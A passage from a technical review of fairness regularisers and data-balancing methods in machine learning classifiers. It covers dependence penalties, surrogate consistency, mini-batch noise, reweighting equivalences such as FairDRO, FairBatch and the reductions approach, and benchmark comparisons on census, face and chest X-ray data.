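Two groups can have equal average scores and still have very different scores. Dependence penalties therefore compare more than the averages. The oldest of the common ones, the prejudice remover, uses the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

U = Σ P(ŷ, a) × log [ P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of prediction and group, and the probabilities come from the model's scores. The ratio in the brackets is the reciprocal of the Kamiran–Calders weight, with the prediction in place of the true label. The penalty is therefore zero only when the prediction is independent of the group.

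Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for two similar values and close to 0 for very different ones. If the groups have the same distribution, two people from different groups are on average as similar as two people from the same group. The penalty measures the shortfall:

MMD² = mean k within A + mean k within B − 2 × mean k between A and B

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) starts from two tables covering every pair of people in a batch of N. Table K records how similar their predictions are, and table L records how similar their groups are. The penalty is

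HSIC = (1/N²) × tr(KHLH)

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. It is large when people with similar predictions tend to share a group. With only two groups, if L contains a 1 for a shared group and a 0 otherwise, HSIC works out as MMD² between the groups' predictions times a constant that depends on their sizes. The practical difference is often where researchers apply them: HSIC usually goes on the predictions, and MMD on the network's internal representation.

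Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second network, the critic, which guesses the group. Wang and colleagues train the critic to make its own loss small, while the classifier minimises

Σ [ ordinary loss − λ × critic's loss ]

Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls as the critic's loss rises. This can remove cues that nobody thought to label, such as clothing. But the penalty depends on how well the critic performs, and both networks keep changing. The researchers therefore trained the critic before letting it influence the classifier. They also gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch, so this penalty also used some data balancing.

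All of these methods aim at statistical parity when applied to all examples together. An engineer can aim at equalised odds instead by applying them separately to examples with positive and negative true labels.

### How the penalties compare

In the FFB benchmark, the largest comparison of regularisers, Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of tabular records and face photographs. They tested gap penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC and two adversarial methods. HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, most clearly on tabular data, but did relatively worse on images. The standard adversarial method was hard to control by adjusting the penalty strength, and its results were scattered. LAFTR, the other adversarial method, had the steadiest fairness during training of any method, so the problem may lie with the standard design rather than with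 adversarial methods in general.

The trade-off comparison measured fairness only by statistical parity and a related distance between the groups' score distributions, so HSIC may not rank first for equalised odds. Some popular datasets were also poor tests. The German credit dataset, for example, covers only 1,000 people, and the equalised odds gap between women and men after ordinary training was 14 points, plus or minus 12 between runs.

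More importantly, the benchmark compared regularisers only with one another and with ERM, not with reweighting or resampling, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats data balancing.

A newer regulariser claims to improve on several of these. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, take the same three averages as MMD but use their logarithms:

U = log(mean k within A) + log(mean k within B) − 2 × log(mean k between A and B)

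The logarithms make the penalty depend on the angle between the two groups' average positions in the kernel's feature space, not the distance between them. The table shows results for two tasks with sex as the attribute: predicting high income in the Adult census data, and predicting whether annotators labelled a CelebA face "attractive". SPD and equal opportunity difference (EOD) are absolute values in percentage points.

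| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Adult: SPD | Adult: EOD | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: SPD | CelebA: EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 | 78.1% | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Gap in mean scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 | 62.4% | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 62.5% | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 | 63.4% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 | 65.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
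| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.1% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On the Adult dataset, every older penalty nearly closed the gap in positive predictions but widened the gap in true-positive rates, with the mean-score penalty more than doubling it. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty shrank both gaps. But it can't have achieved equalised odds as well, because high incomes are much more common among men than women in this dataset.

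The trade-off between the two metrics doesn't appear everywhere. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, all five penalties reduced both gaps.

The CelebA columns are the most relevant to deep networks. On CelebA, all five penalties nearly eliminated the SPD but lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points, a large loss on a task where always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. A weaker penalty would presumably lower accuracy less but leave a larger SPD.

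Liu and colleagues also defend their penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, with a proof that for Gaussian distributions it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse, so the support for the new penalty has to come from the experiments, which didn't include a balancing method either.

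One of their smaller experiments is good evidence that a penalty lets the engineer choose which metric to improve. On a larger set of census incomes, ordinary training left an SPD of 10.3 points between women and men and an equal opportunity difference of 2.1. The penalty for statistical parity reduced the SPD to 1.0 but raised the equal opportunity difference to 5.4. The penalty for equal opportunity reduced both, to 6.3 and 0.5 respectively.

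### A small average gap can hide a large gap in decisions

Fairness regularisers act on a model's scores, so they can miss gaps in the decisions based on those scores. Suppose that four people in group A all score 0.55, while in group B two people score 0.95 and two score 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, so a penalty on the gap between the averages is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier marks everyone in group A as positive and only half of group B.

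Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for this. Each person's error is their decision (1 or 0) minus their surrogate value. The gap in decisions equals the surrogate gap plus the difference between the two groups' average errors. In the example, the average errors are 0.45 for group A and −0.05 for group B, so their difference accounts for the whole decision gap of 0.5. The penalty shrinks only the surrogate gap, and the difference in average errors can be any size.

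People far from the decision boundary cause much of the distortion in fairness penalties, especially when the surrogate has no upper limit. One widely used penalty averages the signed distance from the boundary, so one person 20 units above it cancels out 20 people one unit below it. A surrogate confined between 0 and 1, such as a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, limits both this distortion and how much the penalty can vary.

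The shape of the surrogate curve also affects how closely a model meets a fairness limit. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) trained models under a limit on the disparity between groups' rates of positive predictions. With an ordinary sigmoid, the models missed the limit by a wide margin. With a smoothed step, which follows the jump from 0 to 1 more closely, they almost met it. Rescaling the surrogates also brought the results much closer to the limit. However, a steep curve is nearly flat away from the threshold, so the penalty has little influence on anyone whose score is not already close to it.

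On Adult, choosing between the two penalties by average scores would have meant picking the one with the larger gap in decisions. Among people who really had high incomes, the mean-score penalty left a gap of 11 points between women's and men's average scores, and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty left 15. In actual decisions, the gap was 20 points with the mean-score penalty and 2 with the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty.

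### When minimising a surrogate gives the right decisions

A surrogate that measures the gap poorly could still be useful if minimising it leads to the right decisions. Statisticians call this Fisher consistency. It means that, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, minimising the surrogate loss gives the same decisions as minimising the true objective. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (November 2026), Song, Yang and colleagues worked out when this holds for statistical parity and for equal opportunity.

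They start from the ideal classifier. For statistical parity, if both kinds of error cost the same and group A has the higher rate of positive predictions, the ideal is to mark a person positive when

P(y = 1 | x) > ½ + λ × [ P(A | x) − P(A) ]

The threshold is higher for people whose features suggest they belong to group A. If group membership is an input to the model, each group has a single threshold. With two groups of equal size and λ = 0.3, the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.35, almost the same as those Kamiran–Calders weights produced in the example of two groups of 100.

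A surrogate reaches this ideal if its slopes at the decision boundary meet certain conditions. One condition, which has no counterpart in the theory of ordinary classification, requires the difference between the ordinary loss's slopes for positive and negative examples to equal the difference between the fairness surrogate's slopes for the two groups. So we can't judge a fairness surrogate separately from the loss it accompanies. For statistical parity, though, if this is the only condition that fails, the effect is the same as changing λ. A fairness surrogate that is twice as steep acts like a penalty twice as strong, and an engineer who tunes λ by the measured gap in decisions would correct for that without knowing it.

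The signed-distance penalty meets the conditions when paired with the usual logistic loss. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that the penalty's value can be far from the true gap, because the consistency result concerns where the minimum lies for an ideally flexible model at a given λ. It doesn't make the surrogate's value a reliable measure of fairness, and real models have limited data.

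The consistency result also holds only up to a certain penalty strength. For someone with a 10% chance of a positive label whose features make membership of group A 30 percentage points more likely than average, the limit is λ = 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Above it, the total loss keeps falling as this person's score goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum. This happens because the surrogate penalty has no lower bound. A penalty on the absolute gap between scores of 0 to 1 avoids the problem because it can't fall below zero.

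Song and colleagues show the effect on 150,000 consumer credit records, comparing borrowers under 25 with everyone else. Their linear classifier predicts serious late payment and weights a missed defaulter four times as heavily as a false alarm. Without a penalty, the true-positive rates of the two groups differed by 12.7 percentage points. At λ = 0.9 the difference was 0.15 points, with essentially no increase in weighted error. At λ = 2 it was 48.9 points, far worse than with no penalty.

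The figure of 0.15 is more precise than the data allow. Based on the study's shares, only about 217 of the defaulters were under 25, so chance alone would move their true-positive rate by around three points. The gap probably did shrink a great deal, but we can't tell whether the remaining gap was 0.15 points or 3. The experiments also used only linear models, and the theory doesn't cover equalised odds. For deep networks, the theory can guide the choice of surrogates but offers no guarantee.

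### Why small batches give noisy penalties

Deep networks train on small batches, and the program normally recomputes the penalty on each one. The ordinary loss averages over the whole batch, but a gap penalty compares averages over parts of it, some of which can be tiny.

Han and colleagues used batches of 128 photographs for their CelebA tasks. A random batch of that size contains about one blond man on average, and one batch in three contains none. When there are none, half of the equalised odds penalty for hair colour is undefined, and the program has to skip it. When there is exactly one, his score is used as the score for the whole cell and gets the full push, as happened to A4 and B1 above.

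Suppose that a model is perfectly fair, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between the two groups' averages in a batch then varies by about

0.3 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group. With 64 from each, the typical variation is 0.05. With four from each, it is 0.21, and the average absolute gap is about 0.17 even though the true gap is zero. The penalty then pushes one group up and the other down according to chance, and reverses in another batch.

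These pushes partly cancel out over many batches but leave a bias. When the true gap is zero, the average penalty is proportional to the spread of the scores, so the network can reduce it only by making its scores more alike. A noisy gap penalty therefore also penalises confident predictions, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Such noise may help explain why fairness varied more than accuracy during training for most methods in the FFB benchmark, although Han and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Their batches ranged from 32 people for COMPAS, with about six from the less represented sex, to 4,096 for the largest census datasets. They found that fairness stabilized if training continued until the learning rate was so low that each batch changed the network only slightly.

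Larger batches also help, but they need more memory, and the computation for kernel penalties such as HSIC grows with the square of the batch size. Drawing each batch so that every group or cell has enough members takes less memory and computation. Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theory, in which more balanced data make a surrogate penalty fairer and more stable.

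## The case that the two are versions of one method

Some researchers think that data balancing and fairness terms are nearly the same method. A fairness term changes the direction in which each training step moves the network, and suitable weights on the training examples would move it in the same direction. On this view, adding a fairness term is just one way of choosing those weights.

### Turning a penalty into weights

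Let L(A) and L(B) be the average losses in two groups, and add a penalty on the difference between them:

(L(A) + L(B)) / 2 + λ × | L(A) − L(B) |

While group A has the higher loss, the absolute value is simply L(A) − L(B). Writing ∇ for the gradient, the direction that training follows, the gradient of the whole expression is

(½ + λ) × ∇L(A) + (½ − λ) × ∇L(B)

This is the gradient of an ordinary weighted loss, with a weight of ½ + λ on group A and ½ − λ on group B. If group B has the higher loss instead, the weights swap.

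At λ = 0, the two groups have equal weight, which is plain balancing by group size. At λ = ½, the weights are 1 and 0, and the expression equals the larger of the two losses, so training is equivalent to Group DRO on these two groups. Above λ = ½, the group with the lower loss has a negative weight, so training increases its loss.

If training closes the gap, the groups keep swapping weights, and each group's average weight settles between ½ − λ and ½ + λ. As with Group DRO, fixing the weights at those averages from the start would lead to the same model if the losses were convex and the averages positive, but this isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

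Penalties on scores can also be written as weights, but each example needs its own weight. In the earlier batch of eight people, the statistical parity penalty is equivalent to giving each positive example in group A a weight of 1 − 2λf, where f is its score, and each negative example a weight of 1 + 2λ(1 − f). In group B, the signs before 2λ are reversed. At λ = 1, person A1, a positive with a score of 0.9, has a weight of −0.8, and person A4, a negative with a score of 0.4, has a weight of 2.2. Six of the eight weights are negative, and no balancing scheme in the earlier sections would produce such weights.

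### Fairness constraints as a series of weighted problems

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general algorithm for yes-or-no tasks. The algorithm starts with fairness constraints, such as a limit on how far each group's rate of positive predictions may depart from the overall rate. In each round, it raises the weight on any constraint that the current classifier violates, then trains a new classifier to minimise errors plus the weighted violations. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. If each round's training finds the best classifier, this mixture comes close to the lowest training error that the constraints allow.

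Training each new classifier is a cost-sensitive problem, where every example has one penalty for the answer 1 and another for the answer 0. The answer with the smaller penalty becomes the training label, and the difference between the two penalties becomes the example's weight. For statistical parity with two equal-sized groups, the fairness term adds δ to the penalty for labeling anyone in group A positive and subtracts δ from that penalty in group B. The table applies this to the example with 60 positives in group A and 30 in group B, using a penalty of 1 for an ordinary error.

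| Cell | People | Weight at δ = 0.4 | Training label | Weight at δ = 1.2 | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, negative | 40 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| B, positive | 30 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| B, negative | 70 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

At δ = 0.4 the algorithm only reweights the data, and its weights are close to the Kamiran–Calders weights for the same example. At δ = 1.2 it also changes the labels of 130 of the 200 people.

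Relabelling is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the features reveal everyone's true label and group. A perfect classifier then has zero weighted error under any positive weights, so no positive weights on the true labels can make training prefer a different one. But the perfect classifier violates parity, because it marks 60% of group A and 30% of group B as positive. Once δ exceeds 1, the best classifier instead marks nobody in group A and everybody in group B as positive. Using the perfect classifier ten times in 13 and this second classifier three times in 13 marks 46% of each group as positive. The mixture is right 85% of the time, the most that parity allows in this example.

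Equalised odds rarely needs this, since a perfect classifier already satisfies it. The penalty then applies to each cell rather than to each whole group, and moderate penalties only change the cells' weights. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equalised odds version of their algorithm can produce the Kamiran–Calders weights, even though those weights were designed for statistical parity.

They compared the methods on four tabular datasets, using logistic regression and boosted trees. Their algorithm generally matched or beat the alternatives. The Kamiran–Calders weights gave good accuracy for the amount of disparity that remained, but that amount was often large when the target was statistical parity. A fixed set of weights gives only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness, while the algorithm can produce a range of them.

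Its main drawback for deep networks is that each round requires training a complete classifier.

### FairDRO, a penalty trained through weights

FairDRO, introduced in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023), avoids the repeated training by updating the weights while a single network trains. Its fairness metric is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups within each true class, averaged over the classes. With two classes, this is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so it is zero exactly when equalised odds holds.

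For each class, FairDRO finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the group losses as large as possible, and the network then trains to reduce that sum. The weights have to add up to 1, and a number ρ limits how far they can move from equality, but they may be negative. An identity from earlier work on robust training turns the result into a penalty:

largest weighted sum = mean of the group losses + √(ρ × variance of the group losses)

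The weights that achieve the maximum have an exact formula. For m groups with losses L(a) and mean loss M, the weight on group a is

q(a) = 1/m + √(ρ/m) × (L(a) − M) / D

where D is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the group losses and M.

Suppose the two groups have losses of 0.30 and 0.10. The mean is 0.20, the variance is 0.01 and D is 0.141. The last column gives the λ for which the two-group penalty above produces the same weights.

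| ρ | Weight on the worse-served group | Weight on the better-served group | Weighted sum | Mean + √(ρ × variance) | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.207 | −0.207 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.707 |

With two groups, the square root of the variance is half the difference between the losses, so FairDRO's penalty equals the simple penalty with λ = √ρ / 2. Negative weights become possible once ρ exceeds 1. With m groups, this threshold is 1/(m − 1), or one-third for four groups. With more than two groups, the penalty is also less closely related to the fairness metric, because the variance is no longer exactly proportional to the square of the largest difference.

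With two groups, the weights depend on which group has the higher loss but not on the size of the gap. Losses of 0.11 and 0.10 would give the same weights as 0.30 and 0.10, so the weights can jump when the other group's loss becomes the higher one. Jung and colleagues therefore move the weights only part of the way toward their new values after each pass through the data, in steps that shrink as training goes on.

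The match with the fairness metric holds only when the losses count errors. FairDRO therefore uses actual error counts to set the weights, but trains the network on the weighted cross-entropy.

### The same penalty, minimised directly

If the penalty and the weights are mathematically equivalent, minimising the penalty directly should work equally well. Jung and colleagues tested this with two penalties, one on the largest difference in cross-entropy between groups and one on the spread of the group losses. They used logistic regression for the two tabular datasets (Adult and COMPAS), a ResNet-18 to predict age bands across four ethnic groups in the UTKFace photographs, and a BERT model for toxic comments. For each method, they chose the setting with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy.

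Each entry below gives accuracy and then the gap on their fairness metric, both in per cent. The accuracy figure counts every cell equally.

| Dataset | Balanced cells only | Largest-difference penalty | Spread penalty | FairDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.0 / 6.8 | 80.5 / 4.9 | 80.1 / 4.6 | 79.2 / 2.0 |
| COMPAS | 63.3 / 14.5 | 62.2 / 8.6 | 62.0 / 9.7 | 62.0 / 5.2 |
| UTKFace | 78.8 / 19.4 | 79.2 / 17.6 | 77.3 / 12.3 | 79.5 / 14.3 |
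| CivilComments | 78.1 / 12.2 | 78.1 / 9.8 | Training failed | 77.7 / 7.1 |

Minimising the penalty directly mostly did worse than the reweighted form. The exception is the spread penalty on UTKFace, which left a smaller gap than FairDRO but lowered accuracy by about two points.

In principle, the direct and reweighted versions are equivalent, because they would have the same gradient if both used the same loss throughout and every batch contained the whole training set. In practice, the direct penalty compares cross-entropies on small batches. Even when Jung and colleagues sampled equally from every combination of group and class, a batch held only about 11 photographs per combination on UTKFace and two or three comments per combination on CivilComments. FairDRO's weights don't have to be differentiable, so it can compute them from actual classification errors over the whole training set.

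Small batches probably contain too few examples to estimate a fairness penalty reliably. *fairret* (2023), which describes a library of fairness penalties, reports a test of one penalty on an unfair classifier. The average penalty per batch came close to its value on all 39,133 test examples only at a batch size of about 1,024, and it was mostly meaningless for very small batches.

Jung and colleagues gave every method a loss that counts all cells equally, so their baseline, shown in the column for balanced cells, is the equal-cell reweighting described earlier. FairDRO reduced the gap on all four datasets, and also on CelebA's hair colours, where the gap fell from 14.2 to 2.6 points while accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.0%. The penalty therefore improved on equal-cell balancing alone here, even though the engineer would implement it as weights.

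However, fixed weights were sometimes close behind. On CivilComments, the Kamiran–Calders weights left a gap of 7.8 points, which is within the variation between FairDRO's runs.

### Weights that follow the model

Two other methods arrive at similar weights in different ways. One of them, *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), changes how often each cell appears in the training batches. For equal opportunity, it keeps the total share of positive examples fixed. After each pass through the data, it compares the two groups' losses on positives and moves a small, constant amount of sampling probability to the group with the higher loss. For equalised odds, it also compares their losses on negatives and adjusts the sampling for whichever label has the larger gap.

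FairBatch adjusts its weights in small steps instead of setting them directly to the ½ + λ and ½ − λ of the two-group derivation. Its weights are sampling probabilities, so they must stay between 0 and 1. Roh and colleagues prove that with a single gap and a suitably well-behaved loss, the procedure ends within one step of the best split, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

FairBatch handles statistical parity awkwardly because it keeps the true labels. When all group-label cells are the same size, it aims for equal error rates on the positives and negatives within each group. This produces parity, but only by marking exactly half of each group as positive, and many other classifiers would also satisfy parity.

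With logistic regression, these changing weights did much better than fixed ones. The table shows how much the groups' true-positive rates differed from the overall rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Kamiran–Calders weights | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 23.9 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| AdultCensus | 5.4 | 13.4 | 1.1 |

FairBatch matched the accuracy of ordinary training on COMPAS and was 0.1 points less accurate on AdultCensus. The fixed weights widened the AdultCensus gap, which is less surprising given that they are designed for statistical parity. But they also left a larger statistical parity gap than FairBatch, 5.2 points compared with 1.0.

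The results for deep networks are less impressive. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to predict age from UTKFace photographs, FairBatch cut the equalised odds disparity between races from 31 to 22 points without losing accuracy. Cutting all groups to the same size reduced it to 14 points but lowered accuracy. In Jung and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, FairBatch left a gap of 18.9 points, compared with 12.2 for balanced cells alone. Those tests fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, so the weights may not have had time to settle.

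*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) uses Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but trains one network instead of a randomized mixture of classifiers and allows more than two classes. Rearranging the Lagrangian gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data plus a correction that depends on the multipliers. After every batch, FairGrad changes the multipliers in proportion to the unfairness it has just measured. These changes add up, so even a small gap that persists can produce a large weight, and the weight on a well-served group can become negative.

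Adding up the corrections may also average out some of the noise from small batches. FairGrad produced fair linear models on CelebA at every batch size from 8 to 2,048, although fairness varied somewhat less between runs with larger batches.

Maheshwari and Perrot compared FairGrad on ten datasets with alternatives that included FairBatch, adversarial training and the reductions approach. No method was consistently best on both accuracy and fairness. This is weak evidence that the methods are versions of one method, because we might expect the same result from either closely related methods or unrelated methods of similar quality.

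### What still separates them

The methods all have a weighted form, but they differ in which weights they can reach.

| Method | Weights respond to the model | Negative weights | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran–Calders weights | No | No | No |
| Group DRO | Yes | No | No |
| FairBatch | Yes | No | No |
| FairGrad | Yes | Yes | No |
| FairDRO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reductions approach | Yes | No | Yes |
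| Penalty on scores, rewritten as weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Data balancing, in the sense used so far, uses only fixed weights. Each training step with a fairness penalty also has the form of reweighting, but the weights come from measuring the model's behaviour, so they can't be determined from the dataset in advance.

The measurement also has to be made on the predictions, because a constraint on the training weights does not guarantee anything about them. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, trained ensembles of very small decision trees and updated the weights in every round, but kept the total weight of the positives nearly equal across groups. On Adult, this cut the gap in true-positive rates from 18.5 to 2.9 points, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4%. On COMPAS, the gap fell only from 18.8 to 16.9 points, although the weights satisfied the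 constraint throughout.

The reductions approach does constrain predictions, and in the same experiments it eliminated the gap on the Adult dataset. But its accuracy was 76.1% in all ten random splits of the data, which almost certainly means that it predicted the same label for everyone.

#### Negative weights

Training with positive group weights cannot produce some fair models. Suppose that the most accurate model with equal error rates makes errors on 20% of each group, and that another model makes errors on 15% of group A and 5% of group B. Any average with positive weights puts the second model's error between 5% and 15%, so minimizing the weighted error never selects the fair model. The fair model has the lower weighted error only if group A's weight is above 1.5 and group B's is below −0.5, which corresponds to λ above 1. Maheshwari and Perrot prove the general result for overall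 error rates.

In this example, though, the fair model is worse for both groups. The proof shows that negative weights are necessary exactly when equality means choosing a model that makes more errors on every group, so they are closely tied to levelling down.

FairDRO's results show some of this drawback. Jung and colleagues ran it with and without allowing negative weights. The table gives the gap and the worst cell's accuracy, both in per cent.

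| Dataset | Gap, no negative weights | Gap, negative weights allowed | Worst cell, no negative weights | Worst cell, negative weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.8 | 2.0 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| COMPAS | 6.4 | 5.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| UTKFace | 13.8 | 14.3 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| CivilComments | 7.9 | 7.1 | 67.2 | 62.9 |

Negative weights narrowed the gap on three datasets but didn't raise worst-cell accuracy on any of them. On Adult, worst-cell accuracy was below the 76.9% reached with balanced cells alone. So most of FairDRO's advantage on Adult comes from negative weights, which no balancing scheme has and many engineers would not want to use.

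Negative weights also make training less predictable. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a network can keep lowering a negatively weighted loss by becoming more and more wrong about the better-served group.

#### Changed labels

If the loss counts errors in a binary task, giving one label a negative weight is equivalent to giving the opposite label a positive weight, apart from a constant, so the reductions approach doesn't need negative weights. Under cross-entropy the two options differ, because the loss on a flipped label can't fall below zero, whereas a negatively weighted loss can.

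The difference between keeping and changing labels matters most for statistical parity. Souverain and Égré (2024) demonstrate this in *Fairness Interventions in Classification* with FairDream, a tool that gives errors more weight in groups with few positive predictions. They used it to try to reduce the gap in positive predictions between women and men in census income data, with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) as the classifier. The true-positive rate rose from 18% to 83% for women and fell from 80% to 76% for men. But the new model predicted a positive outcome for only 20% of women, and the much higher rate for men hardly changed. FairDream had moved the model towards equalised odds although the target was parity.

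A simplified version of the reductions approach, which tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps one classifier, marked every woman as a high earner. We would expect roughly this result if the weight was high enough to change all the negative labels among women. Across 16 corrections with three kinds of classifier, the grid method left the smaller gap in positive predictions nine times, and FairDream left the smaller gap in true-positive rates ten times. Those margins are narrow, but the grid method reduced ranking quality far more. Average AUROC was 79% before correction, 59% with the grid method and about 78% with FairDream. With neural networks, both methods reached parity only by producing random classifiers.

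## What direct comparisons found, metric by metric

If penalties and balancing schemes differ mainly in which weights they can reach, we can test whether that difference matters in practice by trying both on the same data. Two of the best-known studies don't make this comparison, because Idrissi and colleagues tested no fairness regulariser and the FFB benchmark included no balancing method. The remaining studies measure different gaps and balance the data in different ways, and both choices affect which approach performs better.

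### Chest X-rays: what a penalty adds to balancing

The X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues has the cleanest design. The researchers, from MIT and four other universities, compared existing methods and had none of their own to promote. Three of the methods use group-balanced batches and add an equalised odds term to the loss, so setting the term's weight λ to 0 leaves plain balancing.

All three penalties are computed separately for positive and negative scans. One compares each group's average score with the overall average, one compares full score distributions using MMD, and one uses an adversary that predicts the patient's group. The researchers also tested Group DRO and two methods that need no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) uses an adversary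 to choose the example weights.

For each method, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the worst-off group the best AUROC on validation data. On the test scans, no method significantly beat balanced training for that group on any metric they tried. Group DRO made no significant difference, and JTT and ARL tended to produce worse models with less reliable scores. Balancing sometimes beat ordinary training, mostly on AUROC.

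Choosing settings this way also kept the penalties weak, because a larger λ didn't help the worst-off group. The selected models therefore still had gaps in their true-positive and false-positive rates. To test stronger penalties, the researchers reran all three at a range of strengths, comparing ethnic groups on the "No Finding" task. At large λ, all three closed the equalised odds gap, but AUROC fell substantially. No group gained on any overall measure of performance, and whenever a group's true-positive rate rose, its false-positive rate rose too. This is a severe form of levelling down, because the worse-served groups also end up worse off.

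Calibration also got worse. A score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 0.7, about 70% are positive. Some of the decline was unavoidable. In the earlier example with 60 positives in group A and 30 in group B, equalised odds held exactly, yet positive predictions were correct for 54 of 58 people in group A (93%) and 27 of 34 in group B (79%). Zhang and colleagues point out that if a guideline recommends treatment above a certain risk, doctors who follow miscalibrated scores would unknowingly apply a different risk threshold to each group.

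The penalties did no better for the worst-off group than balancing by group size, the weaker form of balancing. We can't tell whether balancing the cells would have closed the equalised odds gap without a penalty.

The labels are another problem. A computer program had produced them by reading radiologists' written reports. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. By these labels, even a perfect classifier would have a true-positive rate of about 64%, because it would rightly reject the rest. The error rate didn't differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups, but it was highest for the oldest patients and lowest for those aged 18 to 40. A perfect classifier would therefore appear to serve old patients worse, and an equalised odds penalty would push it to make real mistakes in order to close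 the apparent gap. (The radiologist read only the text of the reports, not the scans, and checked only one of the two labels.)

Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores with hospital records, which don't depend on the program. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clean scan, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died in hospital more often and tended to stay longer. Calibration against the "No Finding" labels did not differ significantly between the groups, so an audit that relied on those labels would have missed these differences.

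### Benchmarks of many methods

A larger comparison on photographs gives balancing a clearer lead, though not on every metric. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024), tested 13 existing methods, again without proposing one. The researchers, from Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained a ResNet-18 ten times for each method on four tasks:

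- recognising blond hair in CelebA, with sex as the attribute
- recognising sex in UTKFace, with age as the attribute
- recognising sex in UTKFace, with race as the attribute
- recognising objects in CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures in which the artificial "sensitive attribute" is whether the picture is in colour or greyscale.

Three of the methods only balance the data, aiming for equal cells: subsampling, reweighting, and oversampling, which duplicates examples from the small cells. Five others add a term to the loss, and the two most relevant here are FDR and MFD. FDR retrains only the network's last layer, with a fairness metric in the loss. MFD trains a network to copy another one, with an MMD penalty that makes the groups' internal representations more similar.

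The table compares subsampling and reweighting with whichever of the five loss terms had the smallest gap on each task and metric. All figures are in percentage points.

| Task (attribute) | SPD: subsampling | SPD: reweighting | SPD: best loss term | Equalised odds gap: subsampling | Equalised odds gap: reweighting | Equalised odds gap: best loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (sex) | 18.6 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 18.3 | 12.7 |
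| UTKFace (age) | 10.9 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 25.6 | 43.2 | 26.5 |
| UTKFace (race) | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10S (colour) | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 7.4 |

Subsampling had a smaller equalised odds gap than every loss term on all four tasks, although its lead on UTKFace with age was well within the variation between runs. For SPD, a loss term was clearly better on two tasks, subsampling was clearly better on one, and there was no real difference on the other. The comparison is biased in favour of the loss terms, because the best of five was selected after the results were known, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. For example, FDR was best on CelebA, but MFD had the smaller SPD when the attribute was age.

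FDR's lower SPD on CelebA is also hard to count as an advantage. Blond hair is so much more common among CelebA's women than its men that even a perfect classifier would have an SPD of around 22 points. FDR and subsampling both fell below that figure, FDR by more, but FDR's equalised odds gap was more than twice that of subsampling.

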